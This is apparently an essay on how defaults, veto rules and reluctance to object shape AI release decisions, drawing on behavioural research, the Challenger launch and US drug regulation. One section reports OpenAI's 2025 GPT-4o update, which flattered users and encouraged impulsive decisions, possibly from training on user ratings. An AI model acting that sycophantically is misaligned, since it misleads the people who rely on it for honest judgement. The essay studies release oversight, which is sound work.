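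People also tend to stay with their current option in real decisions. At Harvard University, only about 3% of employees changed their health plan each year. To check whether they just liked their plans, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared them with new employees, who had no current plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of new enrollees. Some may have had a good reason to stay, because a new plan could mean a new doctor. That reason doesn't apply to pension contributions. Each year, university staff across the country could change how their future contributions were split between two funds at no cost, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so.

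### Organ donors and pension savers

In the best-known study of defaults, a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% agreed, so in this case the opt-in default was the one that changed what people chose.

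Johnson and Goldstein found even larger differences between European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting donors in the opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in the opt-out countries. But the gap in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for other differences between countries, they estimated that an opt-out default raised donations by about 16%. Donations also depend on whether families object and whether hospitals have the staff and equipment for transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

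Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the organ-donor experiment with 1,920 people and got the same kind of result. The default had the same effect whether or not people read that their consent would expire after three years. But they failed to replicate a second classic experiment, in which the default had seemed to influence whether people agreed to hear about future health surveys. The new participants responded to whether the wording was positive or negative, but not to which box was already ticked.

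Pensions provide some of the strongest field evidence. A large American company used to require employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan, then began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out. The plan's financial terms stayed the same. Madrian and Shea (2001) found in *The Power of Suggestion* that participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86%. Many of them also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

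Higher participation didn't necessarily mean more saving. In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) studied three companies and found that, on average, low default contributions and cautious default funds roughly cancelled out the gain from higher participation. Automatic enrolment mostly helped people who would otherwise have saved nothing. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi and another group of colleagues (2024) followed nine plans over a longer period and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, partly because people leave their jobs and withdraw their money.

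### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share who chose it by 27 percentage points on average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 cases, no clear effect in ten, and a negative effect in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, but we can't predict a default's effect in a new setting from the average.

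The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, including defaults. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for this publication bias, the average fell to 0.04. They concluded that the evidence was undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

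Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own set of studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They urged caution about this result because such checks are less reliable when findings vary as much as these did. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite evidence that American government units that test nudges find smaller effects than those reported in academic journals.

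I don't think this reanalysis undermines the basic finding about defaults. It pools many kinds of nudge, and publication bias is a poor explanation for the jump in enrolment at companies that switched to an opt-out system. But it does undermine the idea that defaults reliably have an effect of 27 points.

### Effort, advice, loss and blame

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they matter here because each would call for a different change to a gate.

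The simplest explanation is that changing a default takes effort, because people have to fill in a form or at least think about the question. Johnson and Goldstein let people change their answer with one click and still found a large effect, so paperwork can't be the whole explanation. Thinking also takes effort, and *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly and little or no effect when they had longer. But the new employees in the pension studies had months to opt out and mostly didn't, so extra time probably helps only if people spend it on the decision.

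People may also read the default as advice. Madrian and Shea thought that some employees took the default fund as a recommendation from the company. If so, defaults should work less well when people distrust whoever set them, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this. People would then be more likely to keep a default set by a respected safety team than one set by a sales department.

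A third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias* describes an economist whose wine had risen in value from $10 to $200 a bottle, and who would neither sell it nor buy more at the higher price. If people treat the default as something they already have, leaving it means giving up its advantages, and those count for more than the advantages of the alternative. In one experiment, calling a policy the "status quo" was enough to make it more attractive. As *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) points out, though, this account assumes that losing the current option matters more to people than gaining the alternative. Someone who has no strong preference and doesn't bother to switch would behave the same way.

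Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare these three explanations by having two people rate how strongly each applied in every study. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo. Ease made no measurable difference, but few of the studies had varied it much. It can vary a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile, for instance, replaced a tick-box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement. The ratings were also rough guesses about what participants had been thinking, and they left most of the variation in effects unexplained.

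The last explanation is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself be fatal. Many people refused the vaccine even when it would kill far fewer children than the disease.

In most experiments, doing nothing also keeps things as they are, so omission bias and status quo bias look the same. In 1992, Ritov and Baron separated them with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred to do nothing, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from action. Xiao and colleagues also treat the two biases as distinct and mention evidence that they operate independently.

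### Whether experts do it too

Reviewers at an AI gate know far more about their subject than a new employee knows about pension funds. The closest evidence comes from doctors, whose prescribing software often fills in a number of pills that they can change. In 2018 Alexander Chiu and colleagues reported that when a health system lowered its default for opioid painkillers after surgery from 30 pills to 12, the median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. Other efforts to reduce opioid prescribing might explain some of that fall.

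A 2020 trial by Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues changed the default at random. In two emergency departments, the software suggested 5, 10 or 15 opioid tablets, or left the number blank. The trial covered 104 clinicians and 4,320 prescriptions. Each extra tablet in the default added about 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, so raising the default from 5 to 15 added about two. The default influenced trained clinicians even when they were prescribing addictive drugs. But they mostly didn't accept it as it stood, and a difference of two tablets may have seemed too small to think about. The trial doesn't show how they would treat a default on a major operation.

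A more famous study of experts is much weaker evidence. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges who led parole boards. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break, and the rate recovered after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on refusal, which leaves the prisoner where he is.

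Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session, and those prisoners were less likely to get parole. Danziger's group answered that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account. Favourable rulings also take longer, and Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges could produce much of the fall just by not starting long cases before a break. Because these alternatives are plausible, the study is a poor basis for claims about tired reviewers at an AI gate.

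Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that organisations might show more status quo bias than the students in their experiments did, because people become committed to existing policies. They also pointed out that experimenters always tell participants there is a choice to make, while people at work may not notice one.

### What this suggests for a release decision

None of these experiments involved an AI release, so what follows is inference. All four explanations predict that reviewers will lean towards the default, whichever it is:

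| Explanation | At a default-halt gate | At a default-proceed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Approving a release takes work | Objecting takes work |
| Advice | The rule suggests that models are dangerous until someone shows otherwise | The rule suggests that management expects a launch |
| Loss aversion | Release puts existing safety at risk | A delay takes away a launch that people already count on |
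| Omission bias | Harm from a release that the reviewer approved feels worst | Harm from a delay that the reviewer caused feels worst |

Omission bias makes people cautious only at a default-halt gate, where doing nothing keeps the model from launching. Suppose instead that a model will launch on Friday unless a reviewer objects, and that she has an unclear test result. If she objects and the model turns out to be safe, she has caused the delay, whereas if she stays silent and the model does harm, she has only failed to stop it. The bias therefore gives her a reason to stay silent. If the launch needed her signature, the same bias would give her a reason to hold the model back.

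At a default-proceed gate, status quo bias could work against omission bias, because silence leads to a change. If the reviewer thinks of the status quo as a world without the model, the bias favours an objection. But if the company has announced the launch and customers have made plans, she may already think of the launch as the status quo, and the bias would then favour silence. Ritov and Baron's 1992 results suggest that reviewers would still lean towards inaction in either case, though the study's participants were judging hypothetical scenarios.

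The student equations give a rough illustration of what a bias of this size would mean. If 40% of reviewers would hold a model back when neither option was the default, about 50% would do so with halting as the status quo, and about 33% with release as the status quo. Results vary widely between studies, so the real effect could be much larger or close to zero.

Leaning towards the default does less damage when the designers chose it well. If they worked out that halting does less harm when a result is unclear, a reviewer who halts out of inertia has still made the choice they wanted. The damage comes when decent evidence points the other way, and she holds back a model that should be released or releases one despite a serious warning. Strong evidence should reduce the problem, as strong preferences did among the students, but it probably won't help much if nobody has time to read it.

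If White and colleagues' finding about time pressure applies to OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, where the default is to pause, hurried staff will tend to pause, which is the safer mistake. A default-proceed gate with an equally short deadline would make them more likely to proceed. Companies also shouldn't assume that people will resist the default because a decision is permanent. The organ-donor experiment found no such resistance, though filling in a hypothetical form is very different from publishing a model's weights.

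A company can keep its default and still weaken its influence on the reviewer. It could require her to choose between "release" and "hold" on a form with neither box pre-ticked, and to give reasons for either choice. The model would stay unreleased until she answered, so the gate would still be default-halt, but she would have to act to hold the model back as well as to release it. A threshold written down beforehand could also help. Other research on regret has found that people regret a change less when they had a good reason for it, and a reviewer who objects to a launch could then point to a rule the company had already accepted.

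## Committees, vetoes and the cost of objecting

Companies rarely leave a release to one reviewer, so they need a rule for combining several opinions into one decision. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this problem for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in what the paper calls a polyarchy, any one decision-maker can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

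Requiring every reviewer's approval at a deployment gate reduces false releases and increases false halts, while letting any one reviewer approve, an arrangement called a polyarchy, does the reverse. A company can create a polyarchy without meaning to, for instance if one vice-president refuses a launch and the team can then ask another to approve it.

Suppose three reviewers judge a model independently. Each notices a real danger 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show what happens if reviewers with doubts, right or wrong, stay silent half the time.

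| Objections needed to stop release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous, if half stay silent | Safe, if half stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 94% | 27% | 66% | 14% |
| Two of three | 65% | 3% | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.01% |

Suppose each of three reviewers, judging independently, would stop 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can veto deployment, a dangerous model gets through only if all three miss it, so the committee stops about 94% of dangerous models (1 − 0.4³), along with 27% of safe ones. Requiring two objections stops about 65% of dangerous models and 3% of safe ones, which is better on both counts than relying on a single reviewer.

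Whether halting a release should take one objection or two depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 5% of models are dangerous, then for every 10,000 models a single veto stops 144 more dangerous ones and about 2,300 more safe ones than a two-objection rule. The single veto does less damage if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 16 times as bad as halting a safe one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses the best level of consensus for a committee in this way, as well as its best size given that evaluation costs money.

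A single-veto rule works less well when reviewers keep their doubts to themselves. If half the reviewers with doubts stay silent, the rule catches about as many dangerous models as a two-objection rule with candid reviewers, but it stops five times as many safe ones. To catch 94% of dangerous models again, the company would need eight reviewers instead of three, and they would stop 34% of safe models. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses an engineering theorem that a system can be completely reliable even if its parts aren't, but this requires infinitely many parts and therefore infinite cost.

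### Reviewers who read the same report

The 94% also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who all read the same summary of the test results will all miss the dangers it omits. Suppose the summary omits the danger in a quarter of dangerous models, and each reviewer notices 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but letting any one of the three veto now stops only 74% of dangerous models, and adding more reviewers who read the same summary could not raise this above 75%. Instead of adding reviewers, a company would do better to give one of the three a different source of evidence, such as time to use the model.

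Reviewers also influence one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When the others were unanimous, participants went along with them about a third of the time. One ally who gave the right answer removed most of the effect. The pressure to conform could be stronger at a deployment gate, because a reviewer judging an unclear test result has much better reason to doubt herself than someone comparing lines.

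Discussion doesn't always bring out what each person knows, either. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups choosing between candidates often missed the best one when knowledge of his merits was scattered among different members. The groups tended to talk about what everybody already knew. An easy precaution is for reviewers to write down their judgements before they meet.

### When a veto makes people less willing to object

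A reviewer who wants only the right outcome may still not object. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent may decide that she is mistaken and vote to convict.

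A gate that needs unanimous approval gives reviewers the same reason to doubt themselves. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous and that a false release is 9 times as bad as a false halt, so halting is better above a 10% probability of danger. One of three reviewers sees a warning sign, which raises the probability from 5% to 24%. If she were the only reviewer, she should object. But her objection matters only if the other two approve, and if they approve only when they see nothing wrong, their approval lowers the probability to about 6%, which is below the threshold, so she approves.

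If all three reviewers reason this way, nobody ever objects and approval gives them no information. In the stable outcome, each doubter objects about 75% of the time, and the committee stops 83% of dangerous models. With twelve reviewers, each doubter objects only about 18% of the time, because she expects somebody else to have noticed a real problem, and the committee stops only 74% of dangerous models. Feddersen and Pesendorfer similarly found that a larger jury could convict more innocent people.

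With three reviewers, one who has doubts should always object if a false release is more than about 16 times as bad as a false halt. With twelve, a false release would have to be more than about 24,000 times as bad. Letting any one reviewer veto a release therefore suits a few well-informed reviewers better than a large committee.

The theory has had mixed results in experiments. In 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that many people voted against their own information under a unanimity rule, roughly as predicted. But groups made the equivalent of a wrongful conviction less often under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory had not predicted. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors also can't talk to each other. Peter Coughlan showed in the same year that a straw poll can solve the problem if the jurors want similar outcomes, because each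 can then vote knowing what the others saw. Reviewers who exchange written judgements before discussing them get this benefit with less of the pressure to conform that Asch described.

### Signing and keeping quiet

A company can give three reviewers a veto by requiring all three to sign before it releases a model, or by releasing the model unless one of them objects. A determined reviewer can stop the launch under either rule, but a reluctant one behaves differently under each.

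If reviewers only have a right to object, someone who has doubts but wants to avoid an argument can stay silent, and the model is released. When sign-off is required, her silence blocks the release, and she can only let it through by signing a statement she doesn't believe. Some people will sign anyway. Suppose half of those who notice a danger would rather avoid a confrontation, and a third of these reluctant reviewers would still refuse to sign. Each reviewer then blocks 40% of dangerous models instead of 30%, and the committee stops 78% of them instead of 66%. This effect is in addition to each reviewer's own tendency to go along with the default.

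This reluctance seems common at work. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in 2003, and 85% said they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. Their reasons included fear of being seen as a troublemaker or damaging a relationship, and a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample was small, and having stayed silent once doesn't imply staying silent half the time. Morrison and Milliken had argued earlier that silence can spread through an organisation as employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

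A manager can't assume that a launch without objections is safe, because the reviewers may have been afraid to object. Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing teams in 1996 and found that those with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them.

Required sign-off has its own weaknesses. People who sign dozens of forms may stop reading them, and managers who want a launch can pressure whoever has to sign.

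### The night before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle programme had a sign-off rule of this sort. Before a launch, the contractor for each major part had to confirm that the part was ready to fly. Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket boosters. On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, its engineers argued in a conference call against flying in the cold forecast for the morning. They worried that the rubber seals in the booster joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

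Their evidence was unclear because the worst leak past a seal had happened on the coldest previous flight, but gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. NASA officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center strongly challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend launch.

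Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, later told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this was the reverse of a normal flight review. The contractor's vice-president for engineering gave a similar account. On paper the gate was still default-halt, since NASA needed the contractor's written approval, but the people in the meeting had begun to treat it as default-proceed, with a very high standard of proof for stopping the launch.

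The signature requirement gave little protection either. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. A sign-off rule has to name the person whose signature counts, or managers can look for someone more willing. The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

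Better evidence was already available. The engineers' charts that evening mainly covered flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the flights with undamaged seals, it found that all four launches below 65°F had seal damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If the people who wanted to launch had carried the burden of proof, they would have had a reason to look for this pattern, or at least to wait while someone else did.

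In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers were following NASA's usual practice, which demanded numbers, and that the engineers had a strong worry without the numbers to support it. She disputed the common view that the managers knowingly broke the rules under pressure to launch. If she is right, the committee needs to decide beforehand how much an expert's unquantified doubt should count, as well as protect people who object.

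### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to weigh this kind of doubt in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

The automated tests generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that it "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It had good results from the tests and the trial, and only a few testers' impressions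 against them, so it launched the model.

The rollout began on 24 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and the next day started restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The testers did speak up in this case, but their impressions had to outweigh two sets of favourable measurements. Those measurements were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which may have contributed to the sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it.

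OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had mainly used tests for problems such as deception to track progress. Under the new rules, deception, hallucination (inventing facts), unreliability and personality problems could also block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the user trial looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

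OpenAI's rule gives an expert's doubt some weight against a good score. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers must have doubts, how strong those doubts must be, or who decides when testers and measurements disagree. An executive could still hear that a model feels slightly off and launch it, as happened in April. If two testers wanted to hold back a release, a clearer rule might delay it until someone had investigated their reasons.

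### What discourages AI company staff

On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence to the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public. He also said the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous". He left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture may have changed since.

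Kokotajlo was talking mostly about public statements, so his evidence is only indirectly relevant to what reviewers say in a release meeting. Adler's point is more relevant, because a reviewer who can't comfortably use the word "dangerous" will find it hard to write a convincing objection. In the committee's later report, former employees also described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial reasons not to raise concerns, according to SCL, a British society for technology law.

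The contracts had been a public issue since 2024. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* recounts that departing OpenAI staff had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it from recent exit documents. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out that even an unenforceable agreement can keep people quiet, because an employee may fear the cost of a lawsuit she would eventually win.

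Owning company stock can discourage reviewers from objecting, even without any threat from the company. A reviewer whose savings are mostly in her employer's stock loses money if a delay lowers the share price, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

The companies answered the former employees at the same hearing. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon cited the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model when its alignment falls short, but it reveals less about what happens to a tester who has doubts about a model with good results.

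Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote on X that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had repeatedly broken rules on sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of the employees' former colleagues probably can't either, so the dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect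 whistleblowers.

The Commons committee wants the government to create protected channels for whistleblowers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, looked at cases from 15 industries and concluded that such programmes work better if they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. These measures mainly help someone who has decided to report a company to the authorities, often after the harm has begun. A release committee needs to hear doubts before launch, but its members would find it hard to object anonymously, because in a group of three everyone can guess who objected. Anonymity is easier among several dozen testers, if the company asks each of them to vote "release" or "hold" privately and gives the committee only the count and the reasons.

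## Drug review in the United States before and after silence stopped meaning approval

American drug law is a clear case of a legislature reversing the default at a single gate. From 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object in time. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for FDA approval.

Congress passed the 1938 law after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A company had to file evidence that its drug was safe, and the application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. The agency could extend the wait to 180 days by written notice. If the FDA did act, the burden of persuasion was already on the company, because the agency could refuse a drug that hadn't been shown to be safe without proving it was dangerous. But if a reviewer forgot about an application, the company could sell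 the drug once the waiting period ended.

### How Kelsey held back thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. One of her first applications was for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalls that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The agency had only 12 or 13 medical reviewers, several of them half-time. On the 59th day of each review, staff got a reminder to check that any letter raising concerns had gone out. Kelsey understood that one drug had already won approval because somebody missed the date.

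Kelsey and two colleagues found problems. The chemist noticed mistakes in the translation of German documents. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance of large doses might mean little. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. On 10 November 1960, just as the time ran out, she wrote to the American company, Merrell, that its application was incomplete. The letter restarted the 60-day clock, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found that incomplete too.

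Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had seen the letter but hadn't mentioned it to her. She reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to add a warning to the label, and its representative argued that so many people already took the drug that doctors would have noticed any problem.

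On 30 November 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, had been born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March.

Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she objected because nobody had shown that it didn't. Her case was therefore an unclear result in the sense used here. The 1938 law let her act on that objection, but she had to keep renewing the objection for over a year against a company that wanted to sell the pill by Christmas. She also wanted to settle every problem before approval, because withdrawing an approved drug was slow.

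The delay helped mainly because people in other countries were taking thalidomide. As in Gans's model, the decisive evidence came from use, but European families suffered the harm that produced it. If no other country had sold the drug, waiting would not have revealed the danger unless someone had studied the drug's effects throughout pregnancy.

The gate controlled sales but left trials almost unregulated. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA learned how widely Merrell had distributed the drug only after the company withdrew its application.

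### What the 1962 law changed

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* banned the sale of any new drug without an approval in effect. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but a missed deadline no longer allowed the drug to be sold. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which meant adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The government could now require them to submit animal results that justified a trial before they tested a drug on people.

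It isn't clear that these rules would have caught thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that generally favours less regulation, quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the rules wouldn't have. Laboratories didn't commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and a typical application covered too few newborns to show it. Kelsey might still have asked about pregnancy. But she kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, so the case is better evidence of how much that law relied on a stubborn reviewer than of what the new law could detect.

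The 1962 law also covered drugs whose safety comes into doubt after approval. Sales continue by default, because the FDA must start the withdrawal process and offer the company a hearing. The FDA can withdraw approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug "is not shown to be safe", so it doesn't have to prove harm. Once the FDA has produced new evidence, the company still has to show that the drug is safe. In an emergency, the cabinet secretary responsible for the agency can suspend the approval first and hold the hearing afterwards. An AI gate could divide the burden of proof in the same way, so that it doesn't all move to objectors at launch.

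### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) argued that the new law had hurt the patients it was supposed to protect. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient has not been sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced under the old law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs that companies had already introduced. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the entire fall to the new law.

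Patients lose little from a fall in the number of new drugs if the missing drugs would have been useless. Supporters of the law thought companies were using exaggerated claims to sell drugs that didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if this were common, new drugs would lose sales as doctors learned from experience. But in the markets he studied, new chemical entities from 1960 to 1962 had an average share of 8.3% both one year and four years after their introduction.

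He concluded that the law saved patients little money on useless drugs and cost them $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared. Slightly weaker price competition added about $50 million to that cost. He compared the total effect to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion a year that Americans spent on prescription drugs.

### Replies to Peltzman

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman left other possible causes out of his model and then attributed everything it couldn't explain to the law. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and better safety tests made research more expensive.

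To separate the law's effect from these other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so much of the American decline probably had causes other than the law. After allowing for the British trend, they estimated that regulation had made each new American drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, accounting for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

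This may be too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to meet its rules. The comparison supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced innovation, but not his claim that it caused the whole decline.

The FDA's first defence was that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this, because most academic lists of important new drugs also showed a decline. Peltzman's own figures are slightly more favourable to the law. Using the American Medical Association's drug evaluations and a deliberately broad definition, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70.

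The evidence about older products is stronger. The 1962 law required the agency to review drugs it had approved only for safety since 1938, as FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains. The agency reviewed about 3,400 products and by 1984 had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Roughly a third had not passed, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

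That casts doubt on Peltzman's assumption that four years of experience reveals what a drug is worth. Many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor who sees them recover can easily credit a useless pill. Peltzman also largely left out of his estimate combinations and copies of existing drugs, which made up most new products before 1962. The law may have both removed many useless products of this kind and prevented some valuable new drugs.

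The review also gave companies a strong reason to produce evidence. The FDA withdrew its approval of a group of citrus-based drugs after their maker offered no well-controlled studies, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in a case about those drugs. Products already on sale still had an advantage, because most could stay on the market during the long review.

For AI, the most important omission in Peltzman's estimate is safety. He acknowledged that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, although he said that a separate analysis of them made the law look worse. His main estimate is therefore little help in judging whether the benefits of default halt outweigh its harms when a false release could be a disaster.

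The two estimates also cannot isolate the effect of the default, because the same 1962 law that ended automatic approval also required proof that drugs work and gave the FDA control over trials. Grabowski and colleagues put the average approval time at seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, using data they called crude. Some of that increase probably came from the end of automatic approval, but reviewers also had much more evidence to read.

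### Trials can start after 30 days, but sales need approval

The system that developed after 1962 uses both defaults. Before a first trial in people, a company sends the FDA its plan and the results of its animal tests. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or stop it. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, so the company can't start just because the FDA has done nothing.

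The FDA can put a trial on hold if it has too little information to judge the risk, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. The trial then can't resume until the agency lifts the hold, so a single objection changes the gate from default-proceed to default-halt. Kelsey, by contrast, had to renew her objection each time the review period ran out.

Each phase of trials exposes more people, as the Congressional Research Service (2012) notes, and the company needs more evidence as it goes on.

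| Stage | People exposed | What the company needs | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trials | Usually 20 to 80 | Animal and laboratory results that justify the risk | The trial can start after 30 days |
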